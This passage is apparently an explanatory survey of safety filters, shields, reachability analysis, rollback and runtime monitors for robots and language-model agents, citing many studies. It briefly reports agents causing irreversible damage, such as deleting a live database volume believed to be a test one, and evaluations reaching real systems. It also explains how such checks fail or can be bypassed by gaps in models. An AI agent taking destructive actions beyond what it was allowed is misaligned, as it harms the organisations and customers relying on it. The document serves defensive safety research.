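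This computation starts from the robot's present position and covers only a few steps, unlike the backward passes of the safety game, so the size of the house hardly matters. The safety proof relies on every plan ending with the robot stopped. A robot at rest is safe, and a robot with a safe plan either receives a new plan that passes the check or finishes the old one and stops. It therefore never hits anything, however bad GPT-4o's suggestions are.

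The method doesn't need equations of motion either. Hafez and colleagues drove the robot for 600 steps in an empty space and fitted a simple linear model to the recording. They then enlarged each reachable set to allow for noise and the linear model's errors. The size of the enlargement depends on how abruptly the robot's response can change, which they estimated from the same recording. The proof assumes that this estimate is high enough, but a recording made on a dry floor can't show how the robot brakes on a wet one.

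The simulated robot never collided with anything on an obstacle course or in a furnished house. Checking a three-step plan against three obstacles took 0.04 seconds, and checking a ten-step plan against five took 0.22 seconds. The filter that checked the whole plan let the robot come within 10 centimetres of obstacles. Another filter, which looked only one step ahead, had to keep it half a metre away, too far to fit through an 80-centimetre doorway. A real model car also reached its goal without hitting any boxes, but ten motion-capture cameras tracked its position, and homes don't have those.

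The guarantee covers collisions with stationary obstacles that the sensors detect immediately. It does not cover a moving dog, or objects that a flat laser scan may miss, such as a table top above the scan or a cable below it.

A shield can also enforce rules about how a robot moves. *SafeTap*, a 2026 conference paper by Rodríguez and Sánchez, describes one for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into a 17-bit code for the robot's footfalls, gait, speed, turning and posture. A 20-bit code describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind, battery and disturbances. The rules limit speed on slippery ground to 3 on a scale that runs to 15, and forbid galloping on steep slopes or jumping when the battery is low. The shield treats the surroundings as an opponent, so the rules hold even if the ground turns slippery without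 warning.

In 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, a person's commands led to 495 violations without the shield and none with it. When a language model gave the commands, there were 560 violations without the shield and none with it. A violation here means a breach of the shield's own rules, which a correct shield always prevents, so the result confirms that the software works. It doesn't show that the rules are enough to keep the robot from falling. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that they built a shield instead of a complete controller because a small finite model can't accurately represent terrain and foot contact. The shield also relies on the terrain sensor. If the sensor classes a wet kitchen floor as flat, the robot may gallop across it.

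### Learning what a spill looks like

To prevent a spill with either of these methods, someone would have to describe a soft bag, the sweets inside it and the grip of the robot's fingers. Even the state is hidden, because the cameras can't see where the sweets are in the bag. Yet anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this fact to build what they call a latent safety filter. They trained one for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles:

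1. They recorded 1,300 runs with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag cleanly in 150 and spilled sweets in 150.
2. An image network called DINOv2 converted each picture into a compressed latent state $z$.
3. Another network learned to predict the next latent state from the last few states and the robot's action.
4. People marked the pictures that showed a spill. A classifier learned to give those states a negative margin $\ell(z)$ and all others a positive one.
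5. A reinforcement learner practised inside the predictive model, where spills cost nothing. It learned a value $V(z)$ for each state and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value.

The learner approximates a discounted form of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The discount makes each round of updates shrink the remaining error, so the learner has a single solution to converge to.

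The discount also shortens the warning the filter gives before a failure. Suppose the margin is +1 until a failure that nobody can prevent, and −1 from then on. The equation then gives a value of $1 - 2\gamma^k$ at $k$ steps before the failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative only for the last 68 steps, about four and a half seconds at the Skittles robot's 15 decisions a second. Before that, the value is positive even though the spill is already certain. In practice the filter intervenes at a value above zero, 0.3 for the Skittles robot, which lengthens the warning in this example to about seven seconds.

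The equation averages over the predicted next states instead of including a disturbance chosen to cause a failure. Four good outcomes at +1 and one disaster at −1 therefore average +0.6, which looks safe. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the equation could use the worst of several predictions instead, but the Skittles model makes only one prediction for each action.

### From a toy car to a bag of sweets

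Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with three state variables, few enough to compute the right answer on a grid. Working only from pictures and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Even in this simple setting, with plenty of data, its safety policy failed to avoid a collision from 10 of 250 starting points (4%) where the exact controller always could. A learned policy with access to the car's true position failed from four, so having to learn the world from pictures probably accounts for six of the ten failures.

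They also trained a version on recordings in which the car never turned right. That filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. It erred on the side of caution, as one would expect when a model omits one of the agent's own actions.

A harder simulation required an arm to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the filter detected trouble when the blocks began to tip at step 14, and they finished falling at step 28. Over 50 trials, the unfiltered arm knocked a block over in 36% and the filtered arm in 20%. The filtered arm completed the task in all the remaining trials. An older method called SQRL, which estimates the probability of failure, did worse. Its failure rate was 28% with a risk limit of 10%, and 22% with a limit of 5%, but at the 5% limit the arm left 70%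 of its tasks unfinished.

For the Skittles test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. Given an open bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. With so few trials, the true failure rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A well-trained controller spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not worsen its performance.

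The same filter also worked on green and purple Skittles bags, and on a black tablecloth that was not in its training data. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 recognised the M&M's bags as similar objects, but the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag bends. This is a problem in homes, which contain many things that look alike but behave differently, such as an empty kettle and a full one.

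A filter can also prevent a spill by stopping the robot from doing its task. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a latent filter that switches abruptly to its safety policy keeps the contents in the bag but prevents the robot from lifting it. The paper attributes this problem to the way reachability values are approximated in latent space and proposes a smoother filter.

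Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee. Errors can come from the prediction network, the classifier or the reinforcement learner, and nobody knows how these errors combine. Even a perfect solution would cover only what the training data and labels contain. The labellers marked visible spills, so the classifier was not trained to flag sweets that fall behind the bag, out of sight of both cameras.

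The encoder sets a further limit. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. For example, if the pictures don't show whether the bag is sealed, the same pull looks identical whether or not it will spill the sweets. The encoder is therefore an abstraction in the sense of the earlier section, but a neural network has learned which states to merge, and nobody has checked whether the result is sound. One remedy is to include the safety labels when training the encoder, which helps it keep the information needed to recognise labelled failures, but not unlabelled ones.

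### When the model predicts an impossible escape

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a learned model can fail to predict a danger that is missing from its training data. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed it inside one of them. When the model predicted what would happen there, it produced a picture of the car somewhere else, out of danger. A network tends to predict pictures like those it was trained on. A filter that uses these predictions learns that driving into the region is safe.

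Checking whether the predicted picture looks familiar doesn't help, because it does. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the model has enough experience of the present state and action together. Their method, UNISafe, trains several networks to make the same prediction from different starting weights. Each network $k$ gives a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state, and their disagreement is

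$$u = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms cancel and $u$ is zero. The outcome is then random, like a dice roll, but the networks know the odds. If each network is confident and they contradict one another, $u$ is large, which suggests that the data never covered this case.

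UNISafe counts any prediction with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure. It replaces the margin in the safety equation with

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The reinforcement learner then avoids unfamiliar territory in the same way as it avoids spills, and looks several steps ahead for both.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit for new ones. They set aside some recorded runs and score each by the disagreement level that only a small share of its steps exceed. With 99 such runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, they would take the 95th smallest score as the threshold. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of scoring at or below the threshold.

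This guarantee limits how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar situations it misses. The filter's performance is also sensitive to the threshold. In a test where the car had never encountered a failure, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% after Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3.

They then ran 1,000 simulated trials in which an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one:

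| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

A filter that avoids both ignorance and randomness leaves over a quarter of the tasks unfinished (bottom row), which is why it helps to separate the two. UNISafe still failed in one trial out of five, and it overrode five times as many actions as the simpler filter. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, it also prevented more tower collapses than the simpler filter when the researchers replayed 50 runs that had ended in a collapse.

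The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear later. Researchers can meet these conditions in a laboratory by keeping people away from the table, but they are hard to meet in a kitchen, where people will put down things like shopping bags while the robot is working.

### When the predictors agree and are wrong

The networks in UNISafe learn from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that learned to drive on normal ground and then entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The pictures looked ordinary, the networks' disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle.

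Cao and Bansal rely on a more direct signal. At every step, their filter compares the latent state it predicted with the one it computes from the next camera image. The recent errors give a radius $r$, and the filter judges an action by the worst value within that distance of the predicted state $\hat z$:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\|\,\le\, r} V(z).$$

When predictions are accurate, the radius $r$ is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the slippery zone, the prediction errors grew, so the radius expanded and the filter steered the car away in time. The filter starts each run with the largest permitted radius because it has no prediction errors to use yet. Cao and Bansal report significantly fewer failures than with earlier latent filters, both in simulation and on real hardware, with only a small drop in completed tasks.

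They prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The bound is the sum of a target rate $\alpha$, a tolerance from calibration, and a term that shrinks as the run gets longer:

$$\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ sets how fast the filter adapts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, this term is 0.19 after 100 steps, almost twice the target rate itself, and about 0.02 after 1,000. The bound concerns prediction errors, not accidents, so the few steps on which it permits a large error may include the one that matters. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. If nobody calibrated the filter on slippery ground, the proof doesn't cover the slippery zone, even though the method worked there.

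By design, the signal comes only after the robot has been wrong. This works if a floor is slippery for several metres before an obstacle, because the robot has time to become careful before it gets there. It doesn't work for a wine glass that is more fragile than it looks, because the robot gets no warning before the glass breaks.

### Changing the rule while the robot works

All these filters learn one definition of failure in training, but in a home the definition can change from day to day. A robot might have to keep crumbs away from one end of the table today and sweep them to that end tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying a picture of it.

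The filter encodes the picture and measures how similar the present state is to it. Comparing raw latent codes worked poorly, because two pictures can be similar in ways that have nothing to do with safety. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small extra network to make similarity reflect the distance between the objects' positions. During training, the reinforcement learner treated randomly chosen pictures from the recordings as the thing to avoid, so it could handle many possible rules without retraining. Conformal prediction again sets the threshold, this time from pairs of pictures that people would count as the same failure. At a setting of 10%, the filter should recognise at least 90% of such pairs.

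With the simulated car, AnySafe stayed safe from 92.4% of the starting points, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on a single fixed rule. But it classed 8.2% of the unsafe states as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%, so the flexibility made it miss more unsafe states. Without the extra network, it classed 48% of them as safe.

On a real table, a person steered a robot arm that swept chocolates with a brush, and the filter kept the chocolates out of whichever region the picture showed. It also worked for a region halfway between two that separate fixed filters had learned, where those filters failed. But AnySafe works only with pictures like those in its training data, and it learns which pictures are similar from labelled positions. Given a picture of a wet cup on a laptop, a filter trained this way would keep cups away from that part of the table, even after someone moved the laptop.

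### Rules about what objects are

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, express the rule as a sentence instead. They found that telling the robot's main controller to be careful can have little effect on its actions, so they use a separate filter. The filter feeds the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the sentence into a network originally trained to control robots. A single learned value function then gives the same scene different safety values under different rules. If the proposed action scores too low, the filter samples alternatives and runs the acceptable one nearest to the original.

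The training also needs a way to tell when a rule has been broken. Measuring distance is enough for "don't touch the bowl", but not for rules about spilling or about putting heavy things on fragile surfaces. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, could tell from an image whether a rule had been broken. For this test they made 5,000 simulated runs, about 89% of which contained a violation. In their filtering experiments on moving objects, wiping tables and stacking blocks, the filter reduced violations, but it transferred only partly to new rules, even those of the same kinds as the training rules.

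An ordinary geometric filter can also enforce instructions given in natural language. Tabbara and colleagues describe a 2025 navigation system by Feng, Zhang and Bansal in which a language model turns an instruction into a structured rule, a vision system locates the relevant objects in three dimensions, and the filter enforces the rule.

This would turn the rule "never carry an open drink above electronics" into an obstacle-avoidance problem. Once the vision system has identified the cup and the laptop, the column of air above the laptop becomes the obstacle. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and can slow down by one metre per second every second, it has to start braking 12.5 centimetres before the laptop's edge. The calculation is the same as for the car and the cliff. Nobody has to model the liquid, because the rule forbids carrying the cup over the laptop at all, which is stricter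 than forbidding spills.

The stricter rule blocks some harmless actions, such as carrying a nearly empty cup over the keyboard. It also misses some harmful ones. The robot may put a full cup beside the laptop, where someone could knock it over, or spill coffee by braking hard. Designers can add a wider margin and a limit on braking, but a person or a language model has to think of each addition.

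For the accidents it covers, the rule is more consistent than a forecast. In the earlier power-strip example, the language-model guardrail changed its verdict when the robot proposed the same action again. A forbidden region around the strip would have been the same size both times, but it would exist only if the vision system had recognised the strip, and power strips are often hidden behind furniture.

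## What if no safe action is left?

A wheeled robot can stop when it finds no safe route, and Hafez and colleagues' proof of collision avoidance depends on this. Shields in general have no such default. A safe action is always available while the agent is inside the safe set, but no action can guarantee safety once it is outside, so the agent needs a fallback.

An agent may start outside the safe set, as with the database that has no backup. It can also end up there if the environment does something the model excludes, or if two rules conflict in a situation nobody considered. Könighofer and colleagues suggest allowing only the safest action available, as an alternative to a preset action such as landing. This needs probabilities, because a worst-case model rates every action in a dangerous state as equally bad. Designers can also relax the specification, but then they have to decide in advance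 which rule to give up first.

### Rules that leave no way out

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to find conflicting rules before deployment. They call a shield "proper" if it can always find an action that satisfies every rule, whatever the sensor readings and stored history. Their check looks for a combination of readings and history that leaves the agent no permitted action. Whether a shield is proper is undecidable for some rules that refer to earlier values, so they use only rules whose relevant next values follow from the present state and action.

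The test involved a simulated robot that crosses unknown terrain using 23 laser distance readings. Collision rules limit how far it may turn and move. A loop rule stops it from repeating an action in the same place while the earlier one is still in the shield's memory. The collision rules always allow the robot to stand still, but the loop rule forbids it to do so twice in a row.

Whether the robot runs out of permitted actions depends on the memory's length and on how finely the shield distinguishes actions. With three kinds of action and a memory of 100 steps, the robot ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test runs. With 30 kinds and the same memory, this never happened in 500 runs, but the check proved that it could. Zero failures in 500 runs rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%. With 30 kinds and a memory of 13 steps, the rules passed the check.

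An agent can fail to finish its task even when its shield always has a safe action available. One test agent, which couldn't see the laser readings, reached its goal in 22% of runs and crashed in 78%. The collision shield prevented every crash and raised the success rate to 40%, but in the remaining runs the robot ran out of time, often while moving back and forth. The loop rule raised success to 47%, and picking the safe action closest to the agent's own choice raised it to 69%. Crashes returned in about 1% of runs, which Kim and colleagues attribute to gaps between the laser beams.

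The check can be too strict because it also rejects rules that conflict only in situations the robot can never reach. Office rules such as "Answer every complaint within an hour" and "send nothing without a manager's approval" can also conflict, leaving no permitted action when the manager is away. The check would find this conflict if the model included the manager's absence.

### When stopping is unsafe

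Stopping is the obvious preset action for a software agent. It is safe in a state if doing nothing from then on can never lead to an unsafe state. The backward passes of the safety game can find the states where stopping is safe too, if waiting is the agent's only action. In the six-state database example, these are the two states with a complete backup. With a half-made backup, stopping is one of the five actions that the shield blocks.

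Suppose an agent is migrating a database. It has copied 40,000 of 100,000 customer records to a new table, and the website already reads from the new table. If the agent stops, the other 60,000 customers can't log in until somebody finishes or reverses the migration.

A robot holding a heavy object can stop by staying still or by cutting its power. Staying still drains the battery and heats the motors, while cutting the power may make the robot drop the object unless its arm has brakes. Putting the object down is better, but the robot has to find a clear surface and reach it safely.

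A company's agent pays a supplier but loses its connection before placing the order. If the agent stops there, the company has paid for nothing. If it doesn't know whether the payment went through and retries it, the company may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measured how agents handle such interruptions. It ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, and counted recoveries only where the normal run had succeeded. In the main test, the service carried out a change but its confirmation was lost. Agents on two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When they simply retried after the fault, they recovered in 42.8% of cases. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, each recovered in about 21%.

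Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. If it came before the service had changed anything, the commercial models recovered in 78% of cases by retrying. On four tasks where the fault came in the middle of a change, retrying never worked. Checking the service's state before retrying worked on one of these tasks, a cloud deployment. No method worked on the interrupted database migration, which left half-created tables that did not match the database's catalogue.

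The design of the services affected recovery more than the choice of model. When every service could recognise a repeated request by its label and ignore it, the commercial models recovered from lost confirmations in 97% of cases, with no duplicate payments or messages. The evidence comes from only 12 tasks on imitation services, with one fault at a time. But it suggests that "stop" and "try again" are both poor general fallbacks, and that service developers can do more about the problem than agent developers can.

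### A simple controller that takes over

The simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is a standard control engineering design for systems that can't just stop. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the system. When the system nears the edge of the region where it can still recover, a switch hands control to a second controller that is simple enough to verify.

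That region depends on what the simple controller can do. In the car and cliff example, full braking from 20 metres per second takes 40 metres. If the simple controller brakes at only 2.5 metres per second every second, it needs 80 metres, so it has to take over at least that far from the edge. A weaker simple controller therefore makes the whole system more cautious.

For a software agent, the simple controller would have to work from any state the agent might leave behind, including one where the agent has broken something. It would need its own credentials and would have to finish in a state where stopping is safe. Another language model might do this, but nobody could verify that it would. A program that reverses the agent's recent changes is a better candidate because it doesn't need to understand the task.

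### Undoing instead of foreseeing

*POLAR* (2026) explains that classical planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. If every action is reversible, the agent doesn't need to foresee harm 50 steps ahead, as long as somebody notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is enough for a missing database, which customers report within minutes, but not for a missing archive that nobody opens until the annual audit. Undoing an action also doesn't repair any harm that happened in the meantime.

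Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for building agents this way. They argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it, so the agent should act first and a person should check afterwards. Their software offers two kinds of undo:

- A language model writes a reverse command for each action. For databases and files, the software tests the pair on a small copy in an isolated container.
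- The software uses Git, a version-control program, to record earlier versions of files. For databases, it holds a transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it.

For web services, the first method lets the model be wrong once about how to undo each new command, and then records whether the reversal worked. One such mistake is acceptable for a calendar entry but not for the only copy of a database. The database's own undo is reliable, but other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. Where no undo exists, Patil and colleagues limit the damage through permissions, such as by letting an agent read email but not send it. They describe a design and report no measurements.

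Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents that repair cloud services, with undo at the centre. They measure how bad a state $s$ is by

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service agreements, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the $w$'s are positive weights. A total crash counts as infinite. Each repair goes through three stages:

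1. The system records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything meanwhile.
3. If $\mu$ is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo program reverses them in the opposite order.

In one of their examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises $\mu$ from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. The changes stay because 9 is below the starting value, but a filter that judged each command separately might have blocked the first one. In another, a bad software version raises $\mu$ from 15 to 30, and the undo program brings it back to 15. They prove that, between repairs, the system is never worse than when the agents found the fault.

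However, customers also use the service during repairs and would experience the 30. The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen, Pan and colleagues admit is hard to achieve for every change. And $\mu$ misses damage that sets off no alert, such as the loss of an old backup. STRATUS has a separate rule for this, which refuses actions that have no undo or replaces them, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The rule may miss some destructive commands.

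In tests with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents on two benchmarks. Its developers credit its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. The undo program fits the simplex design well because it works mechanically through a list of recorded changes. The developers are exploring a version in which a language model chooses what to undo, which would make the fallback harder to verify. Field evidence is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found only one study of agent applications in production.

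A snapshot has to cover everything the agent changed. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran 15 trials based on five scripted failures, then checked whether work could resume after a rollback. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, because it ignores untracked files, and work could resume in none of the trials. When they added a clean-up command, work could resume in 12 trials, and the remaining failures came from changed file permissions. With their own system, Cordon, work could resume in all 15, and the median rollback took about four milliseconds.

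Cordon does this by letting the agent work on a copy of its files. The agent sees its own changes, but the real files stay as they were until the whole task passes a check. The copy lasts for the whole task, so the check can cover all the changes together, unlike the one-step sandbox test described earlier. But copying takes longer when there are more files, and nobody can copy a bank's systems or a supplier's ordering system.

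Somebody also has to decide when to undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent ask to return to an earlier state while keeping a written lesson about what went wrong. This helps if the agent knows it is stuck, but not if it has deleted the live volume believing it was a test volume.

If an agent's actions can be reliably undone, a shield needs to predict less. Its designers don't have to model everything a company does with its data, only what the undo depends on, such as snapshots, logs and the credentials for restoring them. The database shield already works this way, since it allows the agent to delete the live volume but never the backup. The smaller model still has to be correct. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the live volume also deleted the attached backups, which were the only means of undoing it.

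### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Many actions have no exact reverse but do have a remedy. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a way to organise such remedies, which they called "sagas". A saga splits a long job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and gives each step $T_i$ a compensating transaction $C_i$. If step $T_4$ fails, the system runs $C_3$, then $C_2$, then $C_1$. For a business trip, the steps might book a flight, a hotel and a car, and the compensating transactions would cancel those bookings.

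Compensating for an action, such as by cancelling a hotel booking, can leave traces like a cancellation fee. It can also fail, since the deadline may have passed by the time the agent cancels. A shield that treats "booked, then cancelled" as the same state as "never booked" misses the possible difference in cost.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adds sagas to language-model agents. The software logs every tool call and, after a failure, looks up and runs the matching compensations. If it finds none for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. STRATUS instead refuses any action without a known undo. RAC's approach lets agents use more tools, but its recovery model under-approximates their side effects. If nobody has written a compensation for "send payment", recovery will leave the payment in place and may still appear complete.

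A language model can also write the compensations while it plans the job. According to *POLAR*, an earlier system called SagaLLM does this. The recovery then depends on the same kind of model that made the mistake.

### Messages that have already left

Computer scientists faced the problem of actions that can't be undone long before language-model agents existed. A distributed system can recover from a crash by returning to a saved state, but doing so doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. If a cash machine has paid out money, restoring the bank's records doesn't bring the notes back. This is called the output-commit problem, and the usual solution is to hold each outgoing message until the system has saved enough information that it will never need to roll back to a point before it sent the message.

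For a crash, the wait may be only the milliseconds needed to write to a disk. But an agent's message has to wait until somebody knows that sending it was right, and saving the state doesn't help anyone determine that.

Cordon holds outgoing messages in an outbox until the end of the task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon records which results each message draws on, so its final check can connect the message to the secret. In 45 risky test tasks, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen, Dong and colleagues built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence about other risks. Once a message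 has left, Cordon can only record it and help to compensate for its effects.

Sah and colleagues divide effects into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Common agent actions fall roughly as follows:

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| edit a file under version control | undo: restore the old version | decisions that someone based on the edit |
| delete an email | undo, if the system kept a copy | nothing |
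| install new software on a server | undo: reinstall the old version | errors that customers met meanwhile |
| book a hotel | compensate: cancel | a cancellation fee |
| pay by card | compensate: refund | fees, and days without the money |
| expose a password | compensate: change it | whatever an intruder did first |
| send an email | neither, only a correction | the reader has seen it |
| reveal a medical record | neither | the loss of privacy |
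| delete the only copy of a file | neither | the loss of the file |

The same command can change groups, as deleting a Railway volume did when the company added its delay. A home robot can put a moved cup back, but it can't restore a broken one.

### What waiting costs

Holding messages in an outbox until the end of the task works well for a final report, but not when the agent needs a reply to continue. For example, if an agent has to ask a supplier for a price, either it sends the question early, with less evidence that the message is harmless, or somebody splits the task into parts and checks each one separately.

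Asking a person adds more delay. When every request was approved, Cordon's 45 tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks under Cordon took about 19 seconds, so each approval must have taken roughly 12 seconds. If the person were in an hour-long meeting, waiting would take up nearly all of the task's time.

People's attention also limits how many actions an agent can refer to them. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing all of them would take more than four hours, while reviewing only the 5% that nobody can undo or compensate for would take about 12 minutes. This saving depends on identifying that 5% correctly.

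An agent waiting for an answer has in effect stopped. So if the website is already failing halfway through a migration, the agent can't safely ask whether to continue. It has to ask before the first change, while waiting is still safe, and the request has to cover every step up to the next state where it can safely stop again.

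## What about consequences that no model contains?

An undo program can reverse only damage that somebody notices, and a shield can prevent only harms that its model and specification include. Designers can restore facts they left out to keep a model small, but a faster computer doesn't help with facts they never had, which are the subject of this section.

### Four kinds of omission

A model can lack the mechanism that makes an action harmful. Suppose a cleaning robot's model records where each bottle stands and which surfaces are dirty, but contains no chemistry. In that model, pouring bleach into a bucket of acidic descaler is no different from any other pouring, although the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

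A model can also leave out a person or another system. Suppose an office agent renames a column in a shared spreadsheet, which its model represents as a harmless edit to one file. A payroll script that nobody mentioned to the designers reads that column on the last Friday of each month, so after the rename, its next run fails to pay anyone.

Sometimes the model is right but the specification omits the harm. For example, a scheduling agent that has to cover every shift on a hospital ward at the lowest cost might give one nurse eleven nights in a row. The model predicts this rota perfectly, but no rule marks it as unsafe.

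Finally, the designers can be wrong about which systems belong to a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that misconfigured tests had reached the real systems of three organisations. A shield for a practice network would not protect against this, because its model would treat every machine the agent could reach as part of the exercise.

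Better predictions would not fix all of these. If a model is missing the chemistry or the script, one of its predictions eventually fails, so a program that compares predictions with observations may catch the gap. But no prediction fails because of the nurse's rota, or when a real server responds just as a practice server would. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Yu (2026) also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, the evaluation of outcomes, the execution of actions and the feedback used for updates.

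### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the premise that any model of a physical system deviates from the system itself. A safety proof about the model covers the real system only while the two agree, so the method derives from the model a set of quick checks that a computer can run during operation.

Their example is a water tank that must never overflow. The controller measures the level $x$ at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds and chooses a flow $f$ in litres per second, negative if the tank is draining. In the verified model, the level changes at exactly the rate $f$, and the controller may choose any flow with

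$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is the tank's capacity. The upper limit is the fastest flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next measurement. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks that the chosen flow is within these limits and otherwise substitutes a safe one, as a shield would.
- The model monitor checks that the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the elapsed time. It raises an alarm if the real tank has behaved differently from the model.
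- The prediction monitor checks, before the flow starts, whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, contains 99, and has its level measured every two seconds. The highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second, which should fill the tank exactly by the next measurement. If a faulty valve lets in another 0.2 litres per second, the model monitor detects the error at that measurement, after 0.4 litres have overflowed.

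A prediction monitor that allows for an error of 0.2 would have limited the flow to 0.3 and prevented the overflow. But if the faulty valve lets in 0.4, the tank overflows again. Somebody has to state in advance the largest error the model might make, and Mitsch and Platzer write that no safety guarantee is possible without that limit.

A theorem prover derives the monitors beforehand, so only arithmetic remains at run time. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the compiled program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The match between the physical environment and the model remains unproved, so the monitors check it during operation.

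The monitors compare the model's predictions only with what the sensors measure. If somebody pours paint into the tank, the level, flow and time all still fit the model. In the office example, the spreadsheet column has its new name, as predicted, and the first sign of a problem appears in employees' bank accounts, which the agent can't see. A gas sensor on the cleaning robot would detect the chlorine, but only after the robot had mixed the chemicals, and only a designer who had thought of fumes would have fitted one.

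Real sensors are also noisy, so a monitor has to tolerate small mismatches. A slow leak can stay within that tolerance for a long time.

### Acting while several models might be true

When a monitor raises an alarm, the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) stops trying to do its task efficiently and instead tries to learn a way back to states where the model holds, but no safety proof covers its actions until it gets there.

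*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every candidate. After each action, it discards the candidates that its observations contradict, which usually permits more actions. One version chooses safe experiments to eliminate candidates sooner.

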